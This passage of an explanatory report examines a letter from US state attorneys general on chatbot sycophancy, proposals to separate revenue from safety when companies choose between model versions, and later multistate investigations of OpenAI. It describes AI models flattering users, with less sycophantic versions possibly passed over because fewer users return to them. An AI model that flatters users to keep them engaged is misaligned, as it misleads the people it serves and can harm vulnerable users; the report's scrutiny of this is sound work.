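The letter attributes sycophancy mainly to a fault in training on human feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's own account of the April update, so it adds no new evidence about the cause. Its demand that companies separate revenue from safety goes further, because that separation would also affect how a company chooses between candidate versions. But the attorneys general did not define "separate", and none of their 16 demands mentions A/B tests or asks companies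 to disclose which metrics they use to decide on a release.

A company could comply by giving a safety team the power to reject candidates before anyone sees their return rates, and by paying that team without regard to growth. In the example, the safety team would reject D and E, and the product team would then choose among A, B and C. Someone outside the company would still need to check the limit the safety team sets, since every candidate would pass a limit of 25%.

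Such letters have no legal force, as Gizmodo points out, but they can strengthen a later lawsuit by showing that a company had been warned. California Insider reports that OpenAI said it shared the attorneys general's concerns and was reviewing the letter, while Microsoft declined to comment.

Investigators have since begun to ask for internal documents. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in June 2026 covering advertising, how the company encourages continued use, and the model's sycophancy. New York and California lead the investigation, which also seeks the company's internal policies for its models (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe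 into possible user harm*). If the documents include test results for versions OpenAI rejected, investigators could check whether it repeatedly passed over less sycophantic ones because fewer people came back to them.
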